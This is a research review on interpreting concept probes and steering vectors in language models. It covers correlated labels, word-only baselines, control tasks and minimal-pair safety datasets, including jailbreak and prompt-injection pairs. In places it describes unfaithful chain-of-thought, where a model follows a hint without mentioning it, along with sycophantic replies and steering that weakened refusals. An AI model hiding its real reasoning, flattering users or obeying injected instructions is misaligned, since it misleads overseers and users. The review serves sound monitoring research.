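Two labels can overlap much more in one direction than in the other. In MS-COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, about 91% of the images with a backpack also contain a person, but only 8% of those with a person contain a backpack (Amjad, Seitz and colleagues, 2026, *Identifying Confusion Trends in Concept-based XAI for Multi-Label Classification*). A "backpack" vector built from these images would probably include much of the "person" concept, while a "person" vector would include very little of "backpack". Documentation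 for a prompt set should therefore give both percentages for each pair of labels.

### Why training does not remove the companion

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a trained probe may still use threats even if anger alone is enough to get every label right. Their proof covers max-margin probes, which place the boundary between "yes" and "no" as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Logistic regression, the usual choice for probes, tends towards the same boundary if trained for long enough on data that a straight boundary can separate.

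Suppose, for example, that the first number in each activation measures anger and the second measures threat. The angry prompts lie at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and the calm ones at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). A probe that uses only the first number classifies all four correctly, and its boundary is 1 away from the nearest example. A probe that adds the two numbers also classifies all four correctly, but its boundary is 1.41 away from the nearest example. Training therefore selects the second probe, which gives threat as much weight as anger and would classify a new calm threat at (−0.5, 1) as angry.

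The outcome depends on the borderline examples. Here, the only borderline angry prompt contains a threat and the only borderline calm one does not. Adding a mildly angry prompt without a threat, at (1, −1), and a mildly calm prompt with one, at (−1, 1), would make the anger-only probe the best choice again. Prompts with rarer label combinations therefore help most if some of them are hard to classify.

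Kumar and colleagues also tested a method for removing an unwanted concept from activations, which repeatedly trains a probe for the concept and deletes the probe's direction. They applied it to classifiers that did not use the unwanted concept, so the removal should have changed nothing. One classifier detected contradictions between sentences, and the unwanted concept was the presence of negation words such as "nobody" and "never". Whenever the contradiction and negation labels were correlated, the classifier's accuracy eventually fell to chance, because the probes' directions also contained information about contradiction. A researcher could easily have mistaken that fall for evidence that the classifier relied on negation.

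### Beards and neckties

*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) studies the problem in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled for 40 attributes. Beards and neckties often appear together because both appear mostly in pictures of men, and the concept vectors for "beard" and "necktie" point in nearly the same direction. The vectors for attributes that rarely occur together, such as a moustache and makeup, point in roughly opposite directions.

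Adding the "necktie" vector to an image generator's activations produced a tie, but also a moustache and glasses. The evidence is a handful of example images, so it doesn't show how often these side effects occur.

Similar cases exist for text. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that in older word vectors, "doctor" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "nurse". It also cites an experiment in which steering a language model towards positive sentiment made it refuse fewer harmful requests.

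These examples don't show where the overlap comes from. The image generator was itself trained on CelebA, so it may represent ties and moustaches together. Or the generator may represent them separately, and the "necktie" vector may have mixed them. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to control how often the concepts occur together.

### An experiment with controlled correlations

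In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences, so they knew every label without asking annotators. Each sentence had a voice (active or passive), a tense (present or past), a sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and a domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, in the present tense, positive and about science.

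The researchers repeated sentences that were both positive and about science to set the nominal correlation between the two labels at values from 0 to 1. They then trained probes and four types of sparse autoencoder on activations from two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The 1,007 test sentences had no built-in correlation between the labels, so a probe that used sentiment to detect science would do worse on them.

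Their first measure was the mean correlation coefficient. For each label, they found the single autoencoder feature that correlated most strongly with it in the training sentences, then measured the correlation again on the test sentences. For probes, they used the probe's score in place of a feature. They averaged the results over the values of each concept and then over the four concepts. A result of 1 means every label has one feature that correlates perfectly with it.

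Probes had the highest coefficients by a wide margin. Their coefficients were steady up to a correlation of 0.5 but dropped sharply at correlations of 0.9 and above. The anger and threat labels in the example have a correlation of 0.75, which falls in the untested range between those values. The best autoencoders were generally sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from the differences between the activations of two sentences. They scored lower than probes at most settings, but their scores were steady even at a correlation of 1. The results were largely the same when past tense and passive voice were the correlated pair.

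At the higher settings, the actual correlation may be lower than the nominal one. Mueller and colleagues describe sampling sentiment uniformly outside science, which would make a third of those sentences positive. If a quarter of all sentences were about science, the actual correlation could then not exceed about 0.58. That might help explain how any method stayed steady at a nominal correlation of 1. If the true correlation were 1, the training labels would not distinguish the two concepts.

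The second set of measures shows how concepts are spread over features. A classifier predicts the concepts from the features, and each feature receives an importance for each concept. Disentanglement (*D*) describes a feature and completeness (*C*) describes a concept:

$$D_i=1+\sum_j p_{ij}\log_K p_{ij},\qquad C_j=1+\sum_i q_{ij}\log_F q_{ij}$$

Here *p*ᵢⱼ is the share of feature *i*'s importance that goes to concept *j*, *q*ᵢⱼ is the share of concept *j*'s importance that comes from feature *i*, and there are *K* concepts and *F* features. Disentanglement is 1 if a feature predicts only one concept and 0 if it predicts all of them equally. With two concepts, a feature whose importance is 80% anger and 20% threat scores only 0.28. Completeness is 1 if all of a concept's importance comes from a single feature. If it comes equally from ten of 1,000 features, completeness is 0.67.

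All the autoencoders had high disentanglement, meaning that most features responded to one concept, but fairly low completeness, meaning that each concept was split over several features. For most types of autoencoder, it took about ten features to recover nearly everything the autoencoder contained about a concept.

### Why steering one feature changed other concepts

Mueller and colleagues expected that steering such features would change only the intended concept. For each label, they set the feature most strongly correlated with it to five times its highest training value. They then used probes on the model's final layer to measure how the odds of every label changed. Selectivity is the change in the intended label divided by the sum of the changes in the labels of the other three concepts.

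| Mean selectivity | Pythia, correlation 0.1 | Pythia, correlation 0.9 | Gemma, correlation 0.1 | Gemma, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU autoencoder | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Top-K autoencoder | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Sparse shift autoencoder | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

A selectivity below 1 means that the side effects add up to more than the intended effect. The sum covers seven to nine other labels, so at a selectivity of 0.5 the average side effect is about a quarter as large as the intended effect. Some features scored well above the mean, and the best reached 1.29.

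Each feature affected several concepts even when steered alone. These side effects did not come from features interfering with each other, because when two features were steered together, the change was almost exactly the sum of their separate changes (R² of at least 0.98). Correlated training data were not the main cause either, since raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 increased selectivity in four of the six comparisons.

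One likely reason is that an autoencoder uses different weights to detect a concept and to change it. One set computes a feature from the activations, and another gives the direction the feature adds back. Disentanglement scores test the first set, while steering uses the second. A feature can therefore respond only to science but still add a direction that later layers process partly as positive sentiment. Mueller and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that most features that detect a concept in the input do not control it in the output. But when they selected features by their influence on the final-layer probes instead, the effects grew and selectivity fell slightly.

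The experiment used short artificial sentences, four concepts and small models, and its strong intervention may have exaggerated the side effects. The results still show that separating concepts well on labelled text does not guarantee that they can be controlled separately.

### Collecting and scoring the rare combinations

The most direct remedy is to include enough angry prompts without threats and enough threatening prompts without anger. If all four combinations are equally common, the difference in means in the example is exactly **a**. But the rarer combinations have only 40 prompts each, so unless the researcher finds or writes more, they would have to discard 840 prompts and keep 160 to balance the set.

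To build a vector, the researcher only needs to match the calm prompts to the angry ones in how often they contain threats. Since 80% of the angry prompts contain threats, the researcher can use the 40 calm threats and ten other calm prompts as the negative examples, and **t** cancels out. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) found that the choice of negative examples substantially changed what concept vectors meant in a skin-cancer classifier.

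Label errors make up a larger share of the labels in rare combinations. Only 5% of the calm prompts contain threats, so a 5% error rate makes half of the threat labels on calm prompts false, as calculated earlier. Annotators should therefore start by rechecking the calm prompts labelled as containing threats.

Scoring within strata means calculating the AUROC for anger separately among prompts with threats and among prompts without them. It needs no new prompts, but the results are imprecise. In the example, a probe that scored prompts at random would often get an AUROC anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 in either stratum. The number of strata also doubles with every companion label, reaching 1,024 with ten labels, and most would be empty.

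Kumar and colleagues propose a single score based on the rare combinations. If *A* is the probe's accuracy on them and *A*\* is the accuracy of a clean probe, the spuriousness score is

$$\left|1-\frac{A}{A^*}\right|.$$

They train the clean probe within one stratum, for instance only on prompts without threats, where threat can't help predict anger. The threat detector gets all 80 of the rare prompts wrong, so its spuriousness score is 1. The clean probe may still use things other than threats that tend to occur with anger, however.

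### Testing each probe against every other label

Scoring anger within strata can still fail to detect a vector that mixes anger and threat. The vector **a** + 0.75**t** gives angry threats a score of 1.75, other angry prompts 1, calm threats 0.75 and other calm prompts 0. Without noise in the activations, its AUROC for anger would be 1 in both strata. But it would also separate threats from non-threats perfectly among calm prompts, where a pure anger vector would have an AUROC of 0.5. Steering with the mixed vector would add threats along with anger.

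A researcher should therefore test every probe on every label and arrange the results in a matrix. Mueller and colleagues did this and found that each probe had near-perfect accuracy on its own label and chance accuracy on the labels of other concepts. A good probe should score at chance on other labels only if the test labels are uncorrelated. In the example, even a perfect anger detector has an AUROC of 0.875 for threats, so the researcher should measure how well the anger probe detects threats separately for angry prompts and calm prompts.

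Nicolson and colleagues define a vector as entangled with a second concept if every example of that concept scores higher on the vector than every non-example. This requires an AUROC of 1, so in noisy data the definition would exclude most vectors that only partly mix the two concepts. Reporting the AUROC is more informative than reporting only whether a vector meets the definition.

Each pair of concepts in the matrix needs to be tested both ways. In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) examined gender and profession in BERT's activations for short biographies. For each concept, they looked for a subspace, a set of directions that together carry it. The gender subspace had only one dimension and, as one would expect of a single number, carried little information about which of 28 professions a person had. The profession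 subspace, however, carried some information about gender. Testing only the gender subspace would have suggested that the two concepts were separate.

The answer also depended on the method used to find the profession subspace. Naowarat and colleagues found one subspace with LEACE, a technique for erasing concepts, and another with logistic regression. Removing the first made gender harder to predict from the remaining activations, but removing the second did not. Activations contain some information more than once, so several different subspaces can predict the same concept equally well. A claim about how two concepts overlap should therefore hold for more than one of these subspaces.

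### Modelling the concepts jointly

Joint modelling estimates all the concepts at once. In the example, a regression that predicts the activations from the anger label alone gives **a** + 0.75**t**, an error called omitted-variable bias. A regression on both labels recovers **a** and **t**. Correlation between the labels makes these estimates less precise, multiplying the variance of each by 1/(1 − *r*²), where *r* is the correlation. For the same precision, the study needs about 2.3 times as many prompts with *r* = 0.75 as with uncorrelated labels, and about ten times as many with *r* = 0.95. The regression also assumes that an angry threat is simply anger plus threat, which only the rare combinations can test.

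*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) introduces a joint method that divides the variation in a layer's activations among all the labelled concepts and reports how much remains unexplained. The method was tested on simulated images that included concepts with no influence on the model. As the correlation between these concepts and influential ones rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that ordinary probes gave them grew by a factor of 8 to 12, compared with at most 1.2 for the joint method.

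They also examined a network that identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy. Ordinary probes pointed to sex and several health measures, while the joint method pointed mainly to sex. When they retrained the network on a sample in which sex was unrelated to drinking, its accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to chance, which supports the joint method's result.

When two concepts are correlated, no calculation can determine which one the variation they share should be attributed to. The method of Rane and colleagues attributes it to the stronger concept, which reduces false alarms but may understate the role of a weaker concept that the model really uses. Like most probes, the method also assumes that concepts are stored linearly, and it can't account for a correlated concept that nobody labelled.

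### Making vectors orthogonal

Erogullari and colleagues instead adjusted the vectors after training. They added a penalty to the usual training objective:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}}+\alpha\,\lVert CC^\top-I\rVert_F^2$$

The rows of *C* are the concept vectors, scaled to length 1, so *CC*ᵀ contains the cosines between them. The penalty is zero when all the vectors are at right angles to each other, and α sets its strength. Researchers can also give more weight to selected pairs, such as "beard" and "necktie".

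The vectors became almost perfectly orthogonal, and their average AUROC changed little at moderate values of α. AUROC rose most for "pale skin" and fell most for "young". When α was too large, the average AUROC collapsed, because vectors can satisfy the penalty without representing anything. In the image generator, the adjusted "necktie" vector added a tie without also adding a moustache.

The adjustment may not recover the model's own directions. In the example, making the anger vector orthogonal to the threat vector by subtracting its projection onto the threat vector leaves 0.28**a** − 0.21**t**. The negative **t** term lowers the score of every prompt that contains a threat. Angry threats, which make up 80% of the angry prompts, then score only 0.07, against 0 for prompts with neither concept. Adjusting both vectors equally would recover **a** and **t**, but only because the two concepts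 are equally common and equally strong here. Building the vectors from balanced prompts is safer when the rare combinations are available.

### When vectors should be similar

Orthogonal vectors are the wrong goal for concepts with related meanings. If annoyance is mild anger, as *GoEmotions* defines it, the two vectors may have the same direction and differ only in length. Removing the annoyance direction from the anger vector would then leave nothing. Past and present tense exclude each other, so their vectors should point in opposite directions rather than at right angles.

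Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024), in *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, argue that good concept vectors should reflect known relationships. In a model of birds, "yellow head" should be closer to "yellow neck" than to "green tail". But they judge which concepts are related by how often those concepts occur together. By that standard, the similarity between "beard" and "necktie" is correct, whereas Erogullari and colleagues treat it as an error.

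One way to find out why the vectors for "anger" and "threat" are similar is to rebuild them from prompts in which the two labels are uncorrelated. If the similarity disappears, it came from how the prompts were sampled. If it remains, the model probably represents the two concepts with shared directions, and forcing the vectors apart would hide that.

This test is impossible when one concept includes the other. If hate speech is by definition a type of offensive language, no prompt can be hateful and inoffensive, and the two labels will be correlated in any set that contains inoffensive prompts. A hate speech probe should then respond to offensive language to some extent. The useful comparison is between hateful prompts and prompts that are offensive but not hateful.

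## Can a probe score well without detecting the concept?

A probe can use any difference between the texts that have a concept and the texts that don't. In the toy set of six prompts, length is an unintended difference. The angry prompts are 11, 11 and 8 words long, and the others are 9, 9 and 7. Ranking the prompts by length gives an AUROC of 7/9, or 0.78, not far below the anger vector's 0.89. The prompts have no length labels, so testing the vector against the other labels in the set would not reveal the problem.

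A probe can also predict labels from topic or wording. If the angry prompts come from a complaints forum and the calm ones from an encyclopedia, a probe may learn to recognise the forum. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes for malicious requests on harmless questions with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process", and the probes flagged 40% to 80% of them. Such probes did well on new prompts from their training datasets but much worse on other datasets. This was true at the first, middle and last layers.

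### What the words alone give away

The usual check is to train a classifier on the prompt text instead of the model's activations. Most studies use TF-IDF, which turns a prompt into a list of numbers, one for each word in the vocabulary. The number is higher if the word occurs often in the prompt and lower if it occurs in most prompts. A linear classifier then learns one weight per word. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compared several versions for detecting unsafe prompts, based on words, word pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and length. The version based on character sequences did best.

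Classifiers that use only the wording of a text can score well. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 for toxic text and jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training). In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026), a classifier predicted which of six levels of thinking a question calls for with 73% accuracy, against 16.7% for guessing. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), word-only classifiers detected sycophantic replies, which tell users what they want to hear, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.97. Probes scored 0.03 to 0.08 higher for Llama and only 0.01 to 0.03 higher for Gemma.

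*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) sensibly treats a probe's accuracy as evidence about the model only to the extent that it exceeds the accuracy of the best baseline, which may be a word-only classifier or always guessing the more common label. The researcher should choose the probe's layer on separate data, because the best-scoring of 30 noisy layers will look more accurate than it is.

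The model computes its activations from the text, so they contain no information about the label that the text lacks, and a powerful enough text classifier could match any probe. A positive margin over the word-only classifier means that the model has put some of this information into a form that a linear probe can use more easily. The model may still represent the concept if the margin is zero. When the words alone are enough to predict the label, the probe and the word-only classifier will both score near the ceiling, whatever the model represents.

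The probe's margin over a word-only baseline also depends on the number of labels. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, the baseline's AUROC for toxicity was 0.84 with 500 labels and 0.90 with about 5,000. A comparison that uses few labels can therefore exaggerate the probe's advantage.

Prompts whose words point to the wrong label make a harder test. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probed Llama 3.1 8B for three aspects of the capabilities a request calls for, and tested the probes on 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording. The probes beat a word-only classifier by 12 to 23 percentage points, depending on the aspect. This is better evidence of detecting the concept than a high score on ordinary requests, where misleading words are rare.

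### Embeddings, shuffled labels and control tasks

*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports several controls side by side for a probe that identifies which of ten emotions a description expresses.

| Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0% |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Nearest average activation, at the selected layer | 52.1% |
| Probe on the embedding layer | 54.5% |
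| Word-only classifier | 54.6% |
| Probe on layer 11 | 63.6% |

The layer-11 probe scores 53.6 points better than guessing, but the word-only classifier scores 44.6 points better than guessing. Assigning each text to the emotion with the nearest average activation, which is close to how researchers build many concept vectors, scores slightly lower than the word-only classifier.

The embedding layer comes before the model has processed any context. It holds one fixed vector per token, so "kill" has the same vector in a threat and in a question about Python. A probe trained on the average of these vectors can use information about which words occur, but not about how they combine. Unlike in TF-IDF, related words tend to have similar vectors, so a probe trained on prompts containing "furious" may also respond to "livid".

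Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, measured how much these vectors can contribute. They trained older types of sentence-reading networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then probed them for tense. When one network started with word vectors pretrained on other text, the tense probe was 82% accurate. When it started with random vectors, accuracy fell to 61%, against 50% for guessing. In a separate test, they trained a network only on past-tense sentences, so tense was useless for the task. The probe was still 83% accurate, the same as for a network trained on an equal number of sentences in mixed tenses. A probe can therefore find information that the network never needed for its task.

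Shuffling the training labels is a much weaker control than it appears, because it breaks the labels' link to every surface cue as well as to the concept. A probe trained on shuffled labels should score close to chance on correctly labelled test prompts even if the original labels depended entirely on punctuation. This control, which gave the 10.6% in the table, would have exposed a programming error, such as test labels getting into the training data, but not a surface cue.

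A control task is more informative. In John Hewitt and Percy Liang's 2019 version, each word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs, including in the test data. A probe can succeed at this task only by memorising words. The gap between its scores on the real and random labels is the selectivity mentioned earlier. This works for properties of single words, such as part of speech, but whole prompts rarely recur, so random labels for prompts can't test memorisation in the same way. Ravichander and colleagues instead made sure that no word that determines a label, such as a verb for tense, appeared in both the training and test data.

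Testing a probe on prompts that other people collected and labelled can reveal cues that all these controls miss, because a cue that comes from the way one group made its dataset should be less useful there. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained a probe and a word-only classifier on the same synthetic conversations and tested both on separate evaluation datasets, where the word-only classifier did much worse. This test can still mislead when the two datasets share a cue, as two sets of toxic comments probably share many slurs.

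### How the Toronto study built its pairs

In *What are They Thinking?*, University of Toronto researchers tried to prevent leakage when creating the texts. The study covered four concepts: ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. The researchers took 30,000 passages of one to three sentences from old books to use as templates, keeping only coherent ones about people. They chose these without any of the four concepts in mind.

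For each template, one copy of GPT-4o wrote a text with the concept and another wrote one without it. Both had to keep the template's sentence structure but change its meaning. One template is "I want the girls to understand this," said Miss Anstice with decision. The ambitious version is "I aim to reach a million followers this year," announced Jake confidently. The version without ambition is "I need the followers to see this," posted Sarah with certainty.

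GPT-4o then labelled every text again, this time using the text and the concept's definition. The researchers kept a pair only if its two texts received opposite labels, and removed pairs that named the concept with words such as "envious" or "democratic". This left between 8,296 and 15,350 texts per concept. Since every template contributed one text with each label, a probe could not predict the label from the template's sentence structure.

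The pairing rule also removes many labelling errors. If every pair really contains one text of each kind and GPT-4o mislabels 8% of texts at random, both labels are right in 84.6% of pairs and both are wrong in 0.6%. The rule discards the rest, so fewer than 1% of the remaining pairs are mislabelled. But the errors are unlikely to be random, because the same model wrote the texts and labelled them. If it treated confidence as ambition, it could write confident texts as positive examples and then label them as positive.

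In Llama-3-8B, a probe on the last token detected ambition with 91% accuracy at layer 15 and 92% at the final layer. At the embedding layer, its accuracy was about 50%, as expected, because the last token is often just punctuation. A probe on the average over all tokens at that layer, however, reached 87%. The templates had standardised the sentence structure, but word choice still predicted most of the labels. In the example, "aim", "reach" and "million" suggest ambition in almost any order.

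The researchers used longer texts to argue that the model does more than collect words. For each concept, they generated 50 stories of 32 sentences, only two of which expressed the concept. The output of the last-token ambition probe rose above 0.5 during those two sentences and fell again afterwards, while a probe on the running average of all tokens did not show this pattern. But a running average over a whole story dilutes every signal, including any telltale words. A fairer comparison would be a word-only classifier applied to one sentence at a time, whose output might also have risen and fallen in the right places.

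They also tested smaller probes, in case a large one was learning the task by itself. To do this, they reduced the activations to fewer numbers, keeping only the directions along which the template texts varied most. At layer 15, accuracy was 78% with 40 numbers and 80% with 80, compared with 91% for all 4,096. A smaller probe can memorise less, so this control makes memorisation a less likely explanation. It does not rule out surface cues, because a probe that counts exclamation marks needs only one number.

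### What the human labels left unchecked

To check GPT-4o's labels, four annotators labelled a sample of the texts, 397 for ambition and 500 for envy, and could mark a text as borderline. Fleiss's kappa was 0.75 for both concepts. The researchers then dropped the texts with too much disagreement or doubt, leaving 360 for ambition and 471 for envy. GPT-4o matched 98% of the remaining human labels for ambition and 93% for envy.

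Those percentages are probably too high for the full sets. If GPT-4o had been right about only half of the dropped texts, its accuracy would have been about 94% and 91%. The researchers also revised the labelling instructions until accuracy on the hand-labelled texts passed 90%, so the instructions may suit those texts better than new ones. The annotators were students and interns, some of them co-authors. Any who had helped write the definitions would probably agree with the other annotators more than an outsider would.

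A single annotator labelled 500 texts for investigation and 600 for democracy, and GPT-4o matched 92% of those labels. Without a second annotator, we can't tell whether GPT-4o or the annotator was wrong when they disagreed, or whether other people would accept the labels they agreed on. This matters most for democracy, which the study defines broadly to include equal rights and accountable leaders. Readers would disagree, for example, about whether democracy is present in a text labelled positive in which a woman suggests that "perhaps the online community could decide".

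### Six sets of minimal pairs

The Toronto pairs share a sentence structure but few words. A minimal pair shares everything except the part that decides the label, so the common words can't help a classifier. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, built six large sets of such pairs after finding that public safety datasets were too easy. A word-only classifier reached an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00 on all 14 public sets where they could score it fairly. On half of them, a probe trained on 32 labels reached 0.90 or more, which left little room to measure the effect of adding labels.

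Each new set has at least a million texts for training and 36,000 for testing.

| Set | Shared by both texts | Different | Positive label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | The start of a factual statement | The fact | The statement is false |
| Sycophancy | The user's phrasing and a reply that agrees | The user's claim | The claim is false |
| Policy violation | A request, usually with a reply | The policy clause shown | The content breaks the clause |
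| General harm | Part of a request's wording | A few words | The request is harmful |
| Jailbreak | A jailbreak template or code, and a refusal | The request inside | The request is harmful |
| Prompt injection | An e-mail, web page or other data, and a refusal | The instruction inside | The instruction is harmful |

In one Truth pair, the true statement is that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army, and the false one is that he served in the United States Marine Corps. Every false answer is the true answer for someone or something else, so the words "Marine Corps" don't by themselves make a statement false. The set covers 37 kinds of fact, such as birthplaces and political parties, and no kind appears in both the training and test data.

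Probes for Truth scored close to chance when trained on 32 labels. With a million labels, the AUROC was 0.82 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 0.94 for the largest. The smallest model needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to its best score, and the largest needed about 240. The near-chance scores with few labels suggest that the pairs removed most of the cues that make public datasets easy.

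Wu and Wei dropped facts whose answer shares a word with its subject, but some cues remained. "The given name of Genichi Kawakami is Gen'ichi" passed the filter because of the apostrophe, and the false version gives the name as Angelo. On statements about given names, a classifier that used a single statement reached an AUROC of 0.85. Wu and Wei kept those statements in the test set.

The labels also test less than the sets' names suggest. In the sycophancy set, the assistant agrees with the user in both texts, and the label depends only on whether the claim is false. A probe that detected false claims but not deference would get every label right. In the jailbreak set, both texts in a pair contain the same jailbreak, so the set can show whether a probe detects a harmful request inside a jailbreak, but not whether it detects the jailbreak itself.

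For general harm, Claude rewrote requests from 31 public sources in the words of an ordinary user and wrote a harmless twin for each. In one pair, the user asks which home printer makes passable "twenty pound" notes or passable "stage money" notes. A typical pair differs by seven words, so the pairs are only loosely "minimal". While Claude was writing, a program counted the words that appeared more on one side. Once a word had appeared on one side in 30 more pairs than on the other, it went on a list of words to use on the other side in later pairs.

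This only partly worked. By the end, pairs with "never" only in the harmful text outnumbered pairs with it only in the harmless text by 13,896. Later editing reduced the difference to 7,377, or 1.4% of the 522,671 pairs. "Never" alone would then give an AUROC of 0.507, but a classifier can combine thousands of weak cues.

A separate label check flagged 5.26% of these pairs, mostly because the harmful request seemed too mild or unclear. Wu and Wei kept the flagged pairs, reasoning that a harmful request is still harmful after a noun changes. If the request labelled harmful in every flagged pair were actually harmless, a perfect detector would have an AUROC of about 0.974.

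### The borrowed labels in the policy-violation set

The policy-violation set takes its content and labels from four public moderation datasets. In one pair, both texts contain a request for help with hacking an ex-partner's social media account and a model's reply. The label is positive when the accompanying policy clause covers cybercrime and negative when it covers physical harm. The content is equally harmful in both texts, so a general harm detector scores at chance. However, a probe may score well by detecting only whether the clause and the content concern the same topic.

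The labels rest on different kinds of evidence. For 39% of the texts, a majority of human annotators chose the positive clause and none chose the negative one. For 45%, the source dataset listed one category for the content but not the other. The remaining 17% come from a dataset that mixes human labels, verdicts from several language models, and synthetic refusals.

Treating an unlisted category as a "no" causes the same problem as treating an unticked box as a "no". Hacking someone's account, for example, is cybercrime but arguably also a privacy violation. If the source had listed only cybercrime, a pair that used the privacy clause as its negative example would have been mislabelled.

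Wu and Wei acknowledge that these labels are likely to be noisier than the others, and suggest this as one reason why their formula, which predicts a probe's error from the size of the model, fits this set less closely. Its predictions were off by 0.016 on average, compared with 0.005 to 0.010 for the other five sets. Larger models also brought the smallest improvement on this set. Label errors would produce that pattern, but so might a task that is harder for larger models to improve on.

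### Labels inherited from how a text was made

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, call a label provenance-inherited if it comes from how a text was produced rather than from a reading by someone who doesn't know the text's origin. For example, a text may be labelled "harmful" because it was written in response to an instruction to write harmful text. Such a label may be correct and still be useless for testing, because a classifier can predict it by recognising traces of the instruction.

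This evidence comes from datasets for testing LLM judges (language models that grade answers), not probes. Given both answers in each pair, a classifier that used only surface features reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public sets. The highest figure, 67.4%, was for votes by people, so surface features can help predict human labels too. In another set, the correct answer had to be no longer than the wrong one, to stop judges from simply choosing the longer answer. This rule reversed the length cue, and the shorter answer was correct in 59.7% of pairs.

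The same datasets looked sound when the classifier received one answer at a time. A word-only baseline should therefore receive the same input as the method it checks. Most probes score single texts, but some steering vectors are computed from the differences between paired texts, which could contain cues that a test on single texts would miss.

By this definition, Wu and Wei's general-harm labels are inherited, because each depends on which side of the pair Claude was writing. The Toronto study partly avoided this by having GPT-4o label the finished texts. Relabelling can correct the label when a text doesn't match its instruction, but it can't remove stylistic traces of the instruction from texts that do match.

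### The cleanest examples did not transfer

In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) studied unfaithful reasoning, where the steps a model writes down are not what produced its answer. Human-labelled examples were scarce, so they constructed others in two ways and compared them with the labelled ones.

The first dataset was unusually clean compared with the others in this section. A model either solved a maths problem normally or received the correct answer with an instruction to justify it. Both kinds of text covered the same problems and ended in the same answers, and the researchers recorded the activations without the instruction present. Probes could tell the two kinds apart in all seven models tested, while classifiers that used only surface features were near chance in five of them.

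In the second method, the researchers took problems that a model had got wrong and asked them again with a hint, such as "I think the answer is B". They kept the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. The normal solutions came from other problems, which the model had solved without a hint, so a probe could use the difficulty of the problem as a cue. A probe that used only the question reached an AUROC of about 0.65 in both Llama and Qwen.

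On the human-labelled cases in Llama, the probe trained on the clean examples had an average AUROC across layers of 0.43 when the model's answer was wrong and 0.56 when it was right. Neither result was evidence of transfer. The probe trained on hints reached 0.62 on the wrong answers, which was statistically significant, while the question-only probe scored 0.41, so difficulty is unlikely to explain the transfer. The probes trained on the clean set may have failed because they had learned how a model writes when told to justify an answer, which may differ from how it writes when unfaithful reasoning arises naturally.

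The advantage of the messier method is not well established. In Qwen, the hint-trained probe transferred with logic problems but not with maths problems. The Llama probe failed with logic problems. The Llama result also rests on only 144 human-labelled cases. The annotators may have been influenced by whether the answer was correct, so their labels could explain some of the failures. Even so, the clean set had passed most of its surface checks, and nothing in those checks indicated that its probes would fail elsewhere.

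### A probe that never saw the concept

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) deliberately built probes to detect the wrong thing. They used ResNet50, a standard image classifier. For each of 148 concepts, they trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with the concept and 50 without. They then collected images without the concept that the probe wrongly classified as containing it, and trained a second probe to detect those images. For the concept "horse", none of the second probe's positive examples contained a horse.

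On new images, the ordinary probes were 81% accurate on average and the deliberately wrong ones 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. The ordinary and wrong probes for each concept also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet". Synthetic images that strongly activated the "car" probe contained roads and vegetation.

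Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from such accompanying features. The accuracy result shows that a probe can score well without being trained on any example of the concept. The cosine similarity between the two probes is weaker evidence, because the first probe chose the second's training images. Even a probe that detected only horse-like features would make some mistakes, perhaps on donkeys, and a second probe trained on donkeys would point in a similar direction. Someone has to look at the first probe's mistakes to see whether they show donkeys or just grass. The same test would be easy on text, where a researcher could read the calm prompts that an anger probe flags and see whether they contain mild irritation or just exclamation marks.

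### Are controlled pairs too unlike real prompts?

Controlled pairs can avoid one validity problem but create another, because good performance on unrealistic texts doesn't guarantee good performance on real ones. Some of Wu and Wei's texts are strange. In one prompt-injection pair, the harmful instruction is "Their account numbers, please." and the harmless one is "Their auction numbers, please." Few real users or attackers write like this, and few people put harmless requests inside elaborate jailbreaks.

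A revealing word may also be part of the concept. The Toronto study removed texts that contained "jealous", but a monitor for envy should respond to "I'm so jealous of her". Whether such a word counts as a leak depends on what the probe is for. Researchers have to exclude it if they claim that the model represents envy beyond the vocabulary of envy, but a monitor can use it if it predicts envy in the conversations being monitored.

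As with the balanced comments in *GoEmotions*, the false alarm rate on controlled pairs is a poor guide to the rate on ordinary text. Half the texts in the pairs are positive, and every negative closely resembles a positive, so a probe may do better on ordinary text than on the pairs.

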